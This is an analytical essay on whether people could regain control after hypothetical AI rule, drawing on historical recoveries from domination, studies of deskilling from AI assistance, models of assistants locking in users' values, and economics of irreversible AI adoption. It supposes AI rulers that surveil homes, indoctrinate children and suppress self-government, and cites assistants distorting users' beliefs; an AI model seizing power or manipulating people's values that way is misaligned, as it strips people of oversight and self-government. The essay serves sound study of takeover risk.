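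The ruled have sometimes freed themselves mainly because their rulers needed their work. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people made up nearly nine-tenths of the population and produced almost all its wealth. They rebelled in 1791, and by 1804 they had defeated a French army, which also lost thousands of soldiers to yellow fever. In Poland, a wave of strikes in 1980 led the communist government to recognise Solidarity, a trade union that soon had about ten million members. The government banned it after imposing martial law in 1981, but could not make the economy work without workers' cooperation, and agreed to partly free elections in 1989. Solidarity won nearly every seat it could contest. By then the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made clear that he would not send troops to save his allies, so Solidarity's success also depended on outsiders.

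### What survived in the people they ruled

Domination can change what people want, and some of the best evidence comes from Germany. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) used 1997 and 2002 surveys of Germans' views on whether the state or private individuals should provide for old, ill or unemployed people. People who had lived in East Germany before reunification wanted the state to do considerably more than West Germans did, even after the researchers allowed for differences in income and other circumstances. The gap was larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer.

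The gap was also closing. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would almost completely disappear in 20 to 40 years. They attributed about a third of the convergence to older people dying and younger ones growing up, and two-thirds to individuals changing their minds. So 45 years of communist rule changed people's values, but the effect might fade in about the same length of time.

One objection is that the two halves of Germany already differed. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann, 2020) shows that before the war, the future East had a larger working class, more communist voters and lower church attendance. About a fifth of East Germany's population also left for the West before the Berlin Wall was built in 1961, and those who left may have liked communism least. Communism may therefore have changed people less than the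 gap suggests. This objection weakens the evidence that communism caused the gap more than it weakens the evidence that the gap was closing. However, East Germans converged with a larger, richer society that they had just joined, and people who escaped from a worldwide AI government would have no such society to join.

Schooling can have a longer effect. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015) analysed surveys from 1996 and 2006. Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later, so the effect of Nazi schooling largely stayed with the people who had experienced it. Half a century after the twelve-year regime ended, the share of committed antisemites among them was two to three times the share in the whole population.

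Other attitudes seem to have passed down for much longer. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Voigtländer and Voth studied German towns that had Jewish communities during the Black Death. In some of them, people blamed Jews for the plague and massacred them. Nearly 600 years later, in the 1920s, attacks on Jews were six times as likely in those towns as in towns with no recorded massacre. The Nazi party's share of the vote in 1928 was also one and a half times as high. The link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration. If the finding is right, local culture can survive many changes of government, but hatreds can survive along with the values people would want to recover.

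Religion in the Soviet Union survived much better as an identity than as a practice. The Communist Party closed most churches, killed many priests and taught atheism in schools for about seventy years. *Russians Return to Religion, But Not to Church* (Pew Research Center, 2014) reports that the share of Russian adults who called themselves Orthodox Christians rose from 31% in 1991 to 72% in 2008, while the share who attended religious services at least once a month rose only from 2% to 7%. Communist rule also had very different results in neighbouring countries. In a later Pew survey, 87% of Poles were Catholic, while 72% of Czechs had no religion. Many Poles had treated the Church as a centre of national resistance since the partitions, whereas many Czechs associated it with Habsburg rule. Whether a religion survived seems to have depended heavily on what it meant to people before communist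 rule.

Material harm can last even if people's values recover. From 1573 to 1812, Spain made more than 200 communities in the Andes send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines, under a system called the *mita*. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) compares districts just inside the system's boundary with those just outside it. Households inside it now consume about 25% less, and the share of children with stunted growth is about six percentage points higher. Dell traces the difference to land ownership and public services. Spain kept large landowners out of the *mita* districts because they would have competed for workers. Elsewhere, these landowners had the influence to get roads built. Two centuries after the forced labour ended, the *mita* districts still had fewer roads and more subsistence farmers.

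### Independence without restoration

Poland had a different system of government when it returned in 1918 than when it disappeared in 1795. The constitution of 1791 had made it a hereditary monarchy with power concentrated among nobles and townsmen. The new state was a republic in which women could vote. Poles had kept their language and a strong sense of nationhood, but their ideas about government had changed along with those of other Europeans. They also lost control again quite quickly. Józef Piłsudski seized power in a coup in 1926, Germany and the Soviet Union invaded in 1939, and communists then ruled until 1989. Whether Poles recovered control in 1918 therefore depends on how long a recovery has to last.

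The three empires that partitioned Poland had surprisingly few lasting effects on its economy. *Cultural vs. Economic Legacies of Empires* (Grosfeld and Zhuravskaya, 2015) compared places on either side of the old partition borders. Religious practice and attitudes to democracy still differed, but most differences in income, education and trust in government had disappeared. Common institutions after 1918 may have erased them, in which case regaining independence helped to reverse some effects of partition.

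Irish did not return to widespread everyday use after Ireland regained independence in 1922. English had replaced it as most people's everyday language during centuries of British rule, helped by famine, emigration and the advantages of speaking English. The new state made Irish the national language and required schools to teach it. In the 2022 census, only about 72,000 people out of more than five million said they spoke it every day outside school. The others were free to speak it too, but most had little reason to switch when their families, employers and neighbours already spoke English. People trying to reverse gradual disempowerment would face the same coordination problem.

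Some losses are complete. The Ubykhs lived on the Black Sea coast until Russia conquered the region in 1864 and drove nearly all of them into the Ottoman Empire. Their descendants still live in Turkey, but they gradually took up other languages, and the last fluent speaker of Ubykh, Tevfik Esenç, died in 1992. Linguists had recorded him at length, so a determined community might still revive some form of the language. Hebrew returned to everyday speech after some 1,700 years, but Jews had continued to read, write and pray in it. Complete records can therefore make it possible to recover a practice long after it has stopped, provided people want to.

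### Whether the persistence is real

Many statistical findings about the distant past are weaker than they look because nearby places resemble each other in soil, wealth, religion and much else. Two unrelated features may both be common in the south and rare in the north, and a simple analysis of hundreds of towns will then find a strong link between them. The analysis treats each town as a separate piece of evidence, although neighbouring towns are largely repeats. In an extreme case, 400 towns might fall into 16 regions, with every town in a region identical. There would then be only 16 independent observations, and the true standard error would be five times the calculated one. A result that seemed almost certain, at five standard errors from zero, would be only one standard error from zero and could easily be chance.

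Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, tested how much this matters by reanalysing 27 studies from leading journals using artificial maps of random values in which nearby places were similar. In most of the studies, a random map often explained the modern outcome better than the historical variable did. The historical variable could also often "explain" a random map with high statistical significance. Kelly concluded that readers should treat such findings with caution unless researchers report how similar neighbouring places are and run simulations like his.

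The evidence for persistence is therefore often weaker than it looks, though history may still have lasting effects. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing close neighbours, as Voigtländer and Voth did in some of their tests of the effects of medieval massacres. Dell compared places along a boundary, and also used records from the intervening centuries to trace how the *mita* could have led to modern poverty. A random map would have no such chain of events behind it. Newer statistical methods, such as the one in Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson's *Spatial Correlation Robust Inference* (2022), also widen the margin of error to allow for similar neighbours. Boundaries and historical records don't completely remove the problem, because the land may differ on the two sides of a boundary and researchers can often find a plausible story for a chance result.

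This problem affects some of these cases more than others. The claim that attitudes lasted for 600 years depends heavily on comparing places. The evidence that East Germans were changing their minds is less vulnerable because it comes from surveys of people at two dates. So the evidence that values shaped by domination can fade within a few decades is somewhat firmer than the evidence that local attitudes can last for centuries.

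### Institutions that people chose to keep

A society can recover from domination without removing everything its rulers introduced. France occupied the Rhineland in the 1790s and then annexed it. The French abolished feudal dues and guilds and introduced a civil code that made all men equal before the law. When Prussia took over in 1815, its government wanted to replace the code with Prussian law, but Rhinelanders successfully defended it, and it stayed in force until 1900. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Daron Acemoglu, Davide Cantoni and colleagues, 2011) found that the parts of Germany where the French had imposed these reforms urbanized faster than other parts, mainly after 1850.

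Japan's constitution is a more recent example. Officials of the American occupation drafted it in about a week in 1946, and the Japanese parliament adopted it with some changes. It gave women equal rights and renounced war. Japan was free to amend it after the occupation ended in 1952, but made no amendments in the constitution's first 75 years.

The fact that people keep an institution is only weak evidence that they would have chosen it. Amending Japan's constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of parliament and a majority in a referendum, so a large minority can preserve it. People may also value an arrangement because they grew up under it. The Rhineland is a stronger case because many who defended the French code could remember the old law and had a real alternative. If people regained control from AI rulers, they might keep the AI-run courts or hospitals. Their decision would be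 better evidence that these institutions were good if they had lived under something else and could still go back to it.

These examples do not justify the domination. The French abolished the Rhineland's guilds, but they also took conscripts and taxes, and people there might have adopted similar laws without an invasion. The examples do show that a people can regain control and sensibly choose not to restore what came before.

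### How far the comparison with AI holds

Every past empire has ended, but this is poor evidence that AI rule would end. Past regimes fell or changed course because of foreign powers, their need for workers or a leader's death. A worldwide AI government might face none of these pressures. Judging by history, AI rule might still end if one of these pressures returned, for instance if AI powers became rivals or depended on people for something.

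AI rulers might also be able to shape the next generation far more thoroughly than human rulers have. Over more than a century, Canada's government and churches sent about 150,000 Indigenous children to residential schools, where staff often punished them for speaking their own languages. The schools did enormous damage, but some children still learned these languages from relatives, and many of the languages survive. Soviet grandparents could likewise teach children to pray at home because the police could not watch every household. An AI ruler could monitor every home and give each child a patient tutor from birth. The survival of so many values under human rulers is therefore only modest evidence that they would survive AI rulers that wanted to eliminate them.

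Other lessons depend less on what the rulers are like. When one regime falls, another often takes its place, because the fall does not by itself give power to the people it ruled. The same could easily happen if AI systems overthrew one another. Acting early would probably still help, since opponents are better placed to use an opportunity while they have organisations, experience and memories of self-government. Faster change could make this early period much shorter than the five years typical of V-Dem's reversals. If people did regain control, they would probably want a different society from the one their ancestors lost, as the Poles did in 1918.

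The historical record may make survival look easier than it is. Researchers can survey Russians about religion and compare incomes in Peru because these peoples outlived their rulers. Peoples who died out have no descendants to survey, and many small languages vanished before anyone wrote them down. The share of conquered peoples that kept their culture is probably lower than the well-known examples suggest.

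On the other hand, AI rulers might leave people's culture alone if they wanted nothing from it. The Ottoman Empire let the Greek Orthodox Church run its own courts and schools, partly because this was a cheap way to govern and tax Christians. Greeks kept their religion and language through almost four centuries of Ottoman rule. They rebelled in 1821 and were close to defeat when British, French and Russian ships destroyed the Ottoman and Egyptian fleet at Navarino in 1827. People under a tolerant AI government might also keep their culture, but they would have no foreign power to help them win independence.

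## Whether people who rely on AI keep the skills and values that recovery needs

Poles were able to use their chance of independence in 1918 because they had kept up a national movement. People under AI rule might also get a chance to regain control, for instance if their rulers came into conflict. To use it, some of them would have to know how to run power stations, hospitals and courts, and enough would have to want to govern themselves. They could lose both the knowledge and the desire while relying on AI for work and advice.

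Nobody has been able to study people under AI rule, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of doctors, students and pilots who have worked with automated help, and from mathematical models that extend such results much further into the future.

### Doctors who worked with AI

Much of the recent worry about deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse when a machine does the work, comes from a study of colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had done more than 2,000 examinations. The doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They used it on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare the doctors'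 unassisted work before and after they got used to having help.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations in the three months after. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

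But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. This could be because busier clinics or different patients lowered detection whether or not the doctors used AI. The largest fall was also at the clinic with the highest initial rate, which often happens when the initial rate was high partly by chance.

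If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have been paying less attention rather than forgetting what adenomas look like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them, and another in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support. The Polish doctors also had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and three months seems a short time to forget so much. Lapsed attention can be restored faster than a forgotten skill, which has to be relearned.

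In a later Norwegian trial, 13 doctors performed about 5,000 colonoscopies in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide. Six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell back to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its initial rate.

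This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and two years of extra practice could have hidden some loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The trial also can't show that a lost skill came back, because nobody tested the doctors without AI during the months they were using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors might have regained their skill after the AI was removed. That is plausible, but testing it would require measuring the same doctors' unassisted work before, during and after a period of AI use.

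Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found that their unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. A commentary on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal". Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, while those with low detection rates did not change significantly. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that over three years, ordinary learning could hide an effect of AI. The literature is also very small. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence about skill retention in only one study, the Polish one.

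### Students and pilots

Students who rely on AI may never acquire some skills in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In each of four mathematics sessions, the students practised a topic and then took an exam on it without help. Those who practised with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on the exam. Those who used a version that gave hints instead of answers did 127% better in practice than students without AI, and about as well on the exam.

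The experiment is good evidence that the way people use AI affects how much they learn. It doesn't show that people lose what they already know, or how long the disadvantage lasts, since the researchers did not follow the students through later months without AI. But failure to learn may matter more than forgetting for people under AI rule. After three or four generations, everyone who had run a power station without AI would be dead, and people's ability to run one again would depend on what younger generations had learned.

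Airline pilots have long relied on automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Schooler and two colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

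If the same pattern holds elsewhere, people under AI rule might keep their practical routines but lose the judgment needed to use them. An engineer might still know how to open every valve in a power station but not which one to open in an emergency. However, the pilots took the tests only once, so the study doesn't show how good they were before they relied on automation or how quickly practice would restore what they had lost. The US aviation regulator already recommends that pilots fly by hand more often when their workload is low.

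None of these studies measured whether people who lost a skill by relying on a machine regained it after the machine was gone. Without that evidence, which matters most for recovery of control, claims that the loss would be permanent rest mainly on theory.

### A model in which skill hardly ever comes back

The most explicit theory is the mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox*. It describes a population's skill H on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share D of tasks that people delegate to AI. Skill changes at the rate

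dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD.

The part before the minus sign describes learning. People learn only from tasks they still do themselves, so learning stops if they delegate everything. They also learn faster if they already know something, because the rate depends on H. The small number e, which the paper sets at 0.01, lets a population with no skill begin to learn. The rest of the equation describes forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. The constants a and b set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

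In a companion equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate. Delegation can then reinforce itself, because it makes people less skilled, which makes AI look better by comparison. In simulations of 100 people, average skill stays above 0.80 if the AI's ability is below 0.80 on the same scale. It ends at 0.59 if the AI's ability is 0.85, at 0.16 if it is 0.90, and at about 0.05 if it is 0.95. Frequent breakdowns reduce the loss because they force people to practise. With an AI of ability 0.90, breakdowns a quarter of the time raise people's final skill from 0.13 to 0.35.

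People could use the time they save to become good at something else. The paper tests this with a two-skill version, and finds that it helps only while AI is bad at one of the skills, and that people lose both once AI is good at both.

The paper's boldest claim is that complete dependence is almost irreversible. It says that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover its skill. In the model, this can be checked by setting D to zero, so that people do everything themselves. The time T they need to get from no skill to a level h is then

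T = ln[(h + e) / (e(1 − h))] / [a(1 + e)].

For h = 0.5 and e = 0.01, this is about 4.6/a. With the value of a = 0.05 used in the paper's supplement, reaching half of full skill takes 92 units of time, not the roughly 2,000 given there. The figure of 2,000 is 1/(ae), the time people would need to go from no skill to full skill if they kept learning at their initial rate. In the model, their learning speeds up at first because what they have learned helps them learn more. The paper's sensitivity analysis also contradicts the supplement, giving a recovery time of about 78 units for e = 0.01.

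How long this is in years depends on a, which the paper estimates from school test scores at 0.013 a year. At that value, people would need about 350 years to get from no skill to 0.5, which is longer than most states have existed. The confidence interval for a, 0.008 to 0.038, gives a range of 120 to 570 years. If a were 0.1, people would need only 46 years and could reverse the loss within a working life.

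The claim about a single decade is wrong even at the slowest of these speeds. The same test scores give a forgetting rate b of 0.004 a year. At that rate, people who delegated everything would lose about 4% of their skill in ten years. If they started at 0.64, the paper's estimate for the average rich country in 2003, they could regain the lost skill in about eight years. Halving their skill would take more than 170 years of complete delegation. Dependence would be more dangerous if people forgot faster, but these test scores don't support a faster rate.

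### What the school scores can show

The estimates of a and b are weak. They come from the mathematics scores of 15-year-olds in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The paper measures delegation by the share of people in each country who use the internet, but people can be online without having a machine do their mathematics. Internet use also rose in every country over these years, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other things that changed steadily, such as teaching methods or the mix of pupils. The paper states that its data can't show what caused the decline.

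The model's fit is also less impressive than it looks. The paper reports that the model explains 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores with only three adjustable numbers, but fitting a separate straight line to each country explains 98.1%. The paper justifies its model by its better score on the Bayesian information criterion, 521 against 541 for the straight lines. This criterion penalises a model for every adjustable number, and lower scores are better. But an equation for how skill changes also needs a starting level for each of the 15 countries, which three shared numbers can't provide. Counting the starting levels as adjustable would raise the model's score by about 69, to about 590, which is well above the straight lines' score and therefore worse.

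Even a perfect fit to these scores would be weak evidence about a population with almost no skill, because none of the 15 countries was close to that level. The time needed to relearn from nothing depends heavily on e, and the paper chose its value instead of estimating it.

A more basic problem is that the model leaves out most of how people learn. Children start with no algebra, and many learn a good deal of it in a few years because they have teachers and books, yet in the model learning from nothing takes 350 years. The paper partly deals with this by letting e stand for training programmes, documents and apprenticeships, and it recommends that societies keep e above 0.10. With e = 0.10, reaching half of full skill takes about 170 years at the estimated a, or 23 years if a is 0.1. With e = 0.25, the highest value in the paper's sensitivity analysis, those times fall to 110 and 14 years.

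Some skills need a teacher as well as books. A surgeon learns partly by having an older surgeon correct her technique, and if the last surgeons have died, new ones may have to repeat mistakes their predecessors had learned to avoid. Video, simulators and well-meaning AI tutors could help, so a society that lost its experts but kept good records would probably need decades rather than centuries to replace them. This estimate is a guess, but it fits what we know about learning better than the model does.

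People under AI rule would have a harder time because they might not be able to stop delegating work to AI (set D to zero). Their rulers might not let them near the power stations. Even if they were free to practise, they might be past Sahoo's reversibility threshold, where rebuilding skills takes more resources than anyone will commit. The model is more convincing on this point than on relearning, because in its equation for delegation people never go back to doing the work themselves while AI remains better at it.

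### Assistants that remember old values

Even skilled people won't try to regain control if they no longer want it. AI could affect what people want by slowing changes in their values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that keeps a record of its user's values and updates it as those values change. As social conditions change, people gradually adopt values that suit the new conditions. But they also talk to their assistants every day, and an assistant that acts on its record pulls them back towards their earlier values.

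Let V be the user's values, M the assistant's record of them, and E the values that would best suit present conditions. Then

dV/dt = w(E − V) + s(M − V)

dM/dt = m(V − M),

where w is how fast people learn from their surroundings, s is the strength of the assistant's pull, and m is how fast it updates its record. People also influence one another in the full model. If everyone faces the same conditions, this doesn't affect the average person's values, because each person's pull on a neighbour is balanced by the neighbour's pull in return.

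Suppose conditions change at a steady speed v. Eventually the user's values and the assistant's record change at that speed too, each some distance behind. For the record to keep up, m(V − M) must equal v, so the record is v/m behind the user. Putting this into the equation for the user gives v = w(E − V) − sv/m, and therefore

E − V = (v/w)(1 + s/m).

Tomašev and colleagues reach the same result. Without an assistant, people lag behind the times by v/w. The assistant multiplies this lag by 1 + s/m, so a strong pull matters much more if the record is slow to update.

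Suppose people learn at 10% a year, which closes 95% of a gap in thirty years, roughly as fast as East Germans' views were converging with West Germans' after reunification. Without assistants, people's values would then lag ten years behind. If the assistant's pull and its updating rate are also 10% a year, the lag would be twenty years. If the assistant updates its record at only 1% a year, the lag would be 110 years, so people today would hold values suited to the time of the First World War. These figures only illustrate how the model works, because nobody has measured the pull or updating rate of real assistants.

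As long as m is positive, the lag eventually stops growing. Tomašev and colleagues call the effect "value lock-in", but it is mostly a delay rather than a permanent state. They prove that people eventually adapt if conditions stop changing and all the rates are positive.

If the assistant never updates its record (m = 0), the user's values change at only w/(w + s) of the speed of social conditions. If w and s are equal, values change at half speed and fall another six months behind every year, so people are more than 50 years behind after a century and more than 500 after a millennium. If conditions instead change once and then stay the same, people move halfway to the new values and stay there.

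Companies are unlikely to build assistants that never update, but something similar could happen if they train every assistant on a fixed statement of values. In an extension of the model, Tomašev and colleagues let the assistant's record depend partly on the user and partly on such a statement. If it follows both at 10% a year, and people's learning rate and the assistant's pull are also 10%, people's values change at two-thirds of the speed of social conditions, so the gap between the two grows forever, as it does when m is zero. Companies could prevent this by revising the statement, provided somebody still had the power to make them do so.

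Assistants may also control what people know about the world. In the example where all three rates are 10%, the lag rises from 20 years to 50 if half of what users learn about present conditions comes from the assistant's old record. Users might not notice. In the model, they stop using an assistant only when it disagrees with them, so they can go on trusting one that shares their outdated values.

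If laws and institutions follow people's values, they slow down too. Tomašev and colleagues call this slowing of both values and institutions "double stagnation". If institutions adjust to public opinion at 10% a year, and the other rates are also 10%, society changes at a third of the speed that outside pressures such as new technology would otherwise cause. Without assistants, the fraction would be half. If the assistants updated their records at only 1% a year, it would be a twelfth.

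### When outdated values would help

The model treats adapting to present conditions as good, but under AI rule people might adapt by becoming content with having no power. Values that change slowly could then help people regain control. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that loyalty to old preferences might protect people when society changes for the worse.

Suppose AI rule begins suddenly and rewards people for giving up the wish to govern themselves. If people adapt at 10% a year and have no assistants, 5% of that wish is left after thirty years. If they have assistants that pull them back toward a record of their earlier values at 10% a year, and update that record at the same rate, 23% is left. If the assistants never update the record, the wish falls to 50% and stays there. Such assistants might be a nuisance in a free society, but they could keep resistance alive under AI rule, though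 the rulers could change their records.

But this protection may not last beyond one generation. The model has no births or deaths, and Tomašev and colleagues say it is reasonable only over periods shorter than a generation. A child born under AI rule would get an assistant with no record of her wanting self-government. Unless it passed on her grandparents' values, it would anchor her values to the only world she had known.

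The model also assumes that assistants pull people towards their own past views, but the evidence that AI can influence people doesn't establish this. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for at least two months. In another, writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In both cases, AI moved people away from their earlier views. AI rulers could use the same ability to make people want self-government less, or people could use it to remind one another why they wanted self-government.

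### When everyone hears the same thing back

Values might also become fixed because many people use the same AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) describes a loop in which a language model learns people's beliefs from what they write, repeats those beliefs to its users, and later learns from what those users write. Users can mistake the model's agreement for new evidence, and the model can be trained on their agreement as if it were new evidence too.

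Suppose everyone is 60% sure of something, which means odds of 3 to 2 in its favour. They ask an AI system that has learned only from them, and it gives the same odds. If they treat this as independent evidence, they multiply the two odds and become 69% sure. The system then learns from their new opinion, and they ask again. The second round makes them 84% sure and the third 96%, although nobody has found out anything new.

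Qiu and colleagues tested the hypothesis with simulated users and with records of real conversations with GPT models. In the real conversations, the diversity of the concepts people discussed dropped suddenly after the release of new model versions and stayed lower. The hypothesis predicts this, but new versions also attract different users and kinds of work, which could also explain the drop. People who discuss a narrower range of things with a chatbot may also still disagree as much as ever about politics. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that values have started to become less diverse, though it is a reason to watch for this.

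Losing minority views could seriously hinder efforts to regain control, because an unpopular idea can become useful later. If 5% of people under AI rule still believed in self-government, they might persuade others after a crisis. If a shared AI had already convinced that 5% to adopt the majority's view, people would have to think of the idea again or find it in old books.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude by whether they risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe risks were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 seriously risked distorting the user's beliefs about reality, and about one in 2,100 seriously risked distorting their value judgments. At that rate, someone who has three conversations a day would have one that seriously risked distorting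 their value judgments about every two years, though the risk is concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships.

In some of these conversations, users asked Claude to judge whether a partner was behaving badly, and it gave a firm verdict after hearing only one side. In others, it wrote whole messages to a partner or relative, which users seem to have sent unchanged. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such harm, so a company that trained its AI mainly to please users might make the problem worse. Such conversations also became more common over the period studied, but that could partly reflect changes in who used Claude and what they discussed.

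The study measured the potential for harm in conversations, not lasting changes in people. A user who lets Claude write an apology may still be able to write the next one herself, or she may have begun to doubt her own judgment. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for months and then see how they handled such situations after a period without AI.

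## How possible irreversibility should affect choices made beforehand

Governments and companies have to decide how much to hand over to AI before anyone knows how hard it would be to recover from AI rule. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, when they asked whether to develop wild land that nobody could later restore. They found that keeping a choice open is worth more when useful information is still to come.

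### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, introduced the idea that economists now call option value or quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version. A landowner can develop a tract of land now or wait one period, by which time she will know what development and preservation are worth. If she develops now, she can't go back. The option value is

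E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]),

where D and P are the future values of developing and preserving the land, and E means the expected value. The first term is what she can expect if she chooses after learning the values, and the second is what she can expect if she chooses now. The difference is never negative, because she is free to ignore what she learns. It doesn't depend on her disliking risk.

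Suppose a government is deciding whether to let AI systems run its courts. In the first decade, the AI courts would do 10 units more good than human courts. In the second, there is an 80% chance that they would do another 10 units of good and a 20% chance that they would do 60 units of harm. If the government waits a decade, it will find out which.

If the government can close AI courts without loss when they prove harmful, adopting the courts now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18, and waiting is worth 8. If it can't close them, adopting them now is worth 10 + 8 − 12 = 6, and waiting is still worth 8. In that case the government should wait, even though the courts would do more good than harm on average.

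By waiting, the government gives up the first decade's benefit of 10 and avoids an expected harm of 0.2 × 60 = 12. If the possible harm were below 50, or its probability below one in six, the government should adopt the courts now even though it could never close them. Arrow and Fisher likewise held that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits but that the project can still be worth doing.

A government that overlooked what it would learn by waiting would make the wrong choice. It would put the expected value of the AI courts in the second decade at 8 − 12 = −4, assume that if it refused them now it would also refuse them later, and adopt them now for an apparent gain of 6. The option value here is 8, which *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) treats as a tax that would correct this mistake. A tax of 8 on adopting now would turn the apparent gain into a loss of 2.

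In finance, "option value" usually means the net value of waiting, the amount by which waiting beats adopting now, which is only 2 in this example. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) distinguishes this from the environmental measure, which is the value of learning if one waits. A large option value in the environmental sense is therefore not enough to show that waiting is best.

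### How people learn about the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) recommend adopting AI slowly. In their main numerical example, a new technology that improves faster than the old one has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which, if it happens, comes after twenty years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology at that point can't switch back, and they suffer continuing damage of one to five times their output. The longer the technology goes without a disaster, the less likely one is ever to happen. By their formula, the chance falls from 20% to about 8% after twenty years and 3% after forty. The best plan is to start with the safest sectors and reach full adoption after about forty years.

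If the new technology improves faster than this, adoption should, surprisingly, be slower, taking almost sixty years to complete. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This holds only if the possible damage exceeds what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

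The paper's adoption schedule is slow partly because it assumes the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is very little to lose by waiting at first. If the technology started out 50% more productive, the paper's formula would have the safest 12% of sectors adopt it immediately and the last ones after about thirty years.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too quickly, because other people bear part of the harm. They suggest taxes, or a "regulatory sandbox" in which low-risk sectors may adopt freely while others wait. The police and the army would be obvious candidates to wait.

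Their model assumes that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows that the advice can change if people learn only by using AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4, and the next period counts for 90% as much as this one. A regulator who can't learn should allow AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full adoption would reveal the harm and the regulator could then stop it, the regulator should allow AI if the chance of harm is below about 39%.

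Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, a regulator who would otherwise adopt AI fully may have reason to hold back, while one who would otherwise refuse it may have reason to adopt some to learn.

In the court example, if the government can learn only by using AI courts, waiting is worth nothing, because it would face the same bad gamble ten years later. Adopting AI in all courts now is worth 6, so it is better than waiting, even though the government can't undo it. But the government could try AI in a tenth of its courts. If this trial revealed whether AI courts were harmful, it would be worth 1 + 8 − 1.2 = 7.8, almost as much as learning without a trial.

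However, a small trial might miss the harm. Gans assumes that the chance of noticing it equals the share of adoption, so a trial in a tenth of the courts would miss it 90% of the time. The trial would then be worth only 0.6, and the best plan would be to use AI in about 92% of the courts straight away. So the case for speed depends on whether discovering a problem requires use, and on how much use it requires.

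Long before the debate about AI, Fisher and Hanemann drew a similar distinction between what people can learn only by developing a site and what they can learn without developing it. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without clearing it. Fisher and Hanemann thought people could usually investigate environmental harm without going ahead with a development.

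AI seems to involve both kinds of learning. Researchers can test a model for deception before anyone depends on it, but they may not discover how it affects schools until many students use it. Learning by doing is a much weaker argument for speed when the danger is subordination, because people who discovered the problem could no longer act on it. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks.

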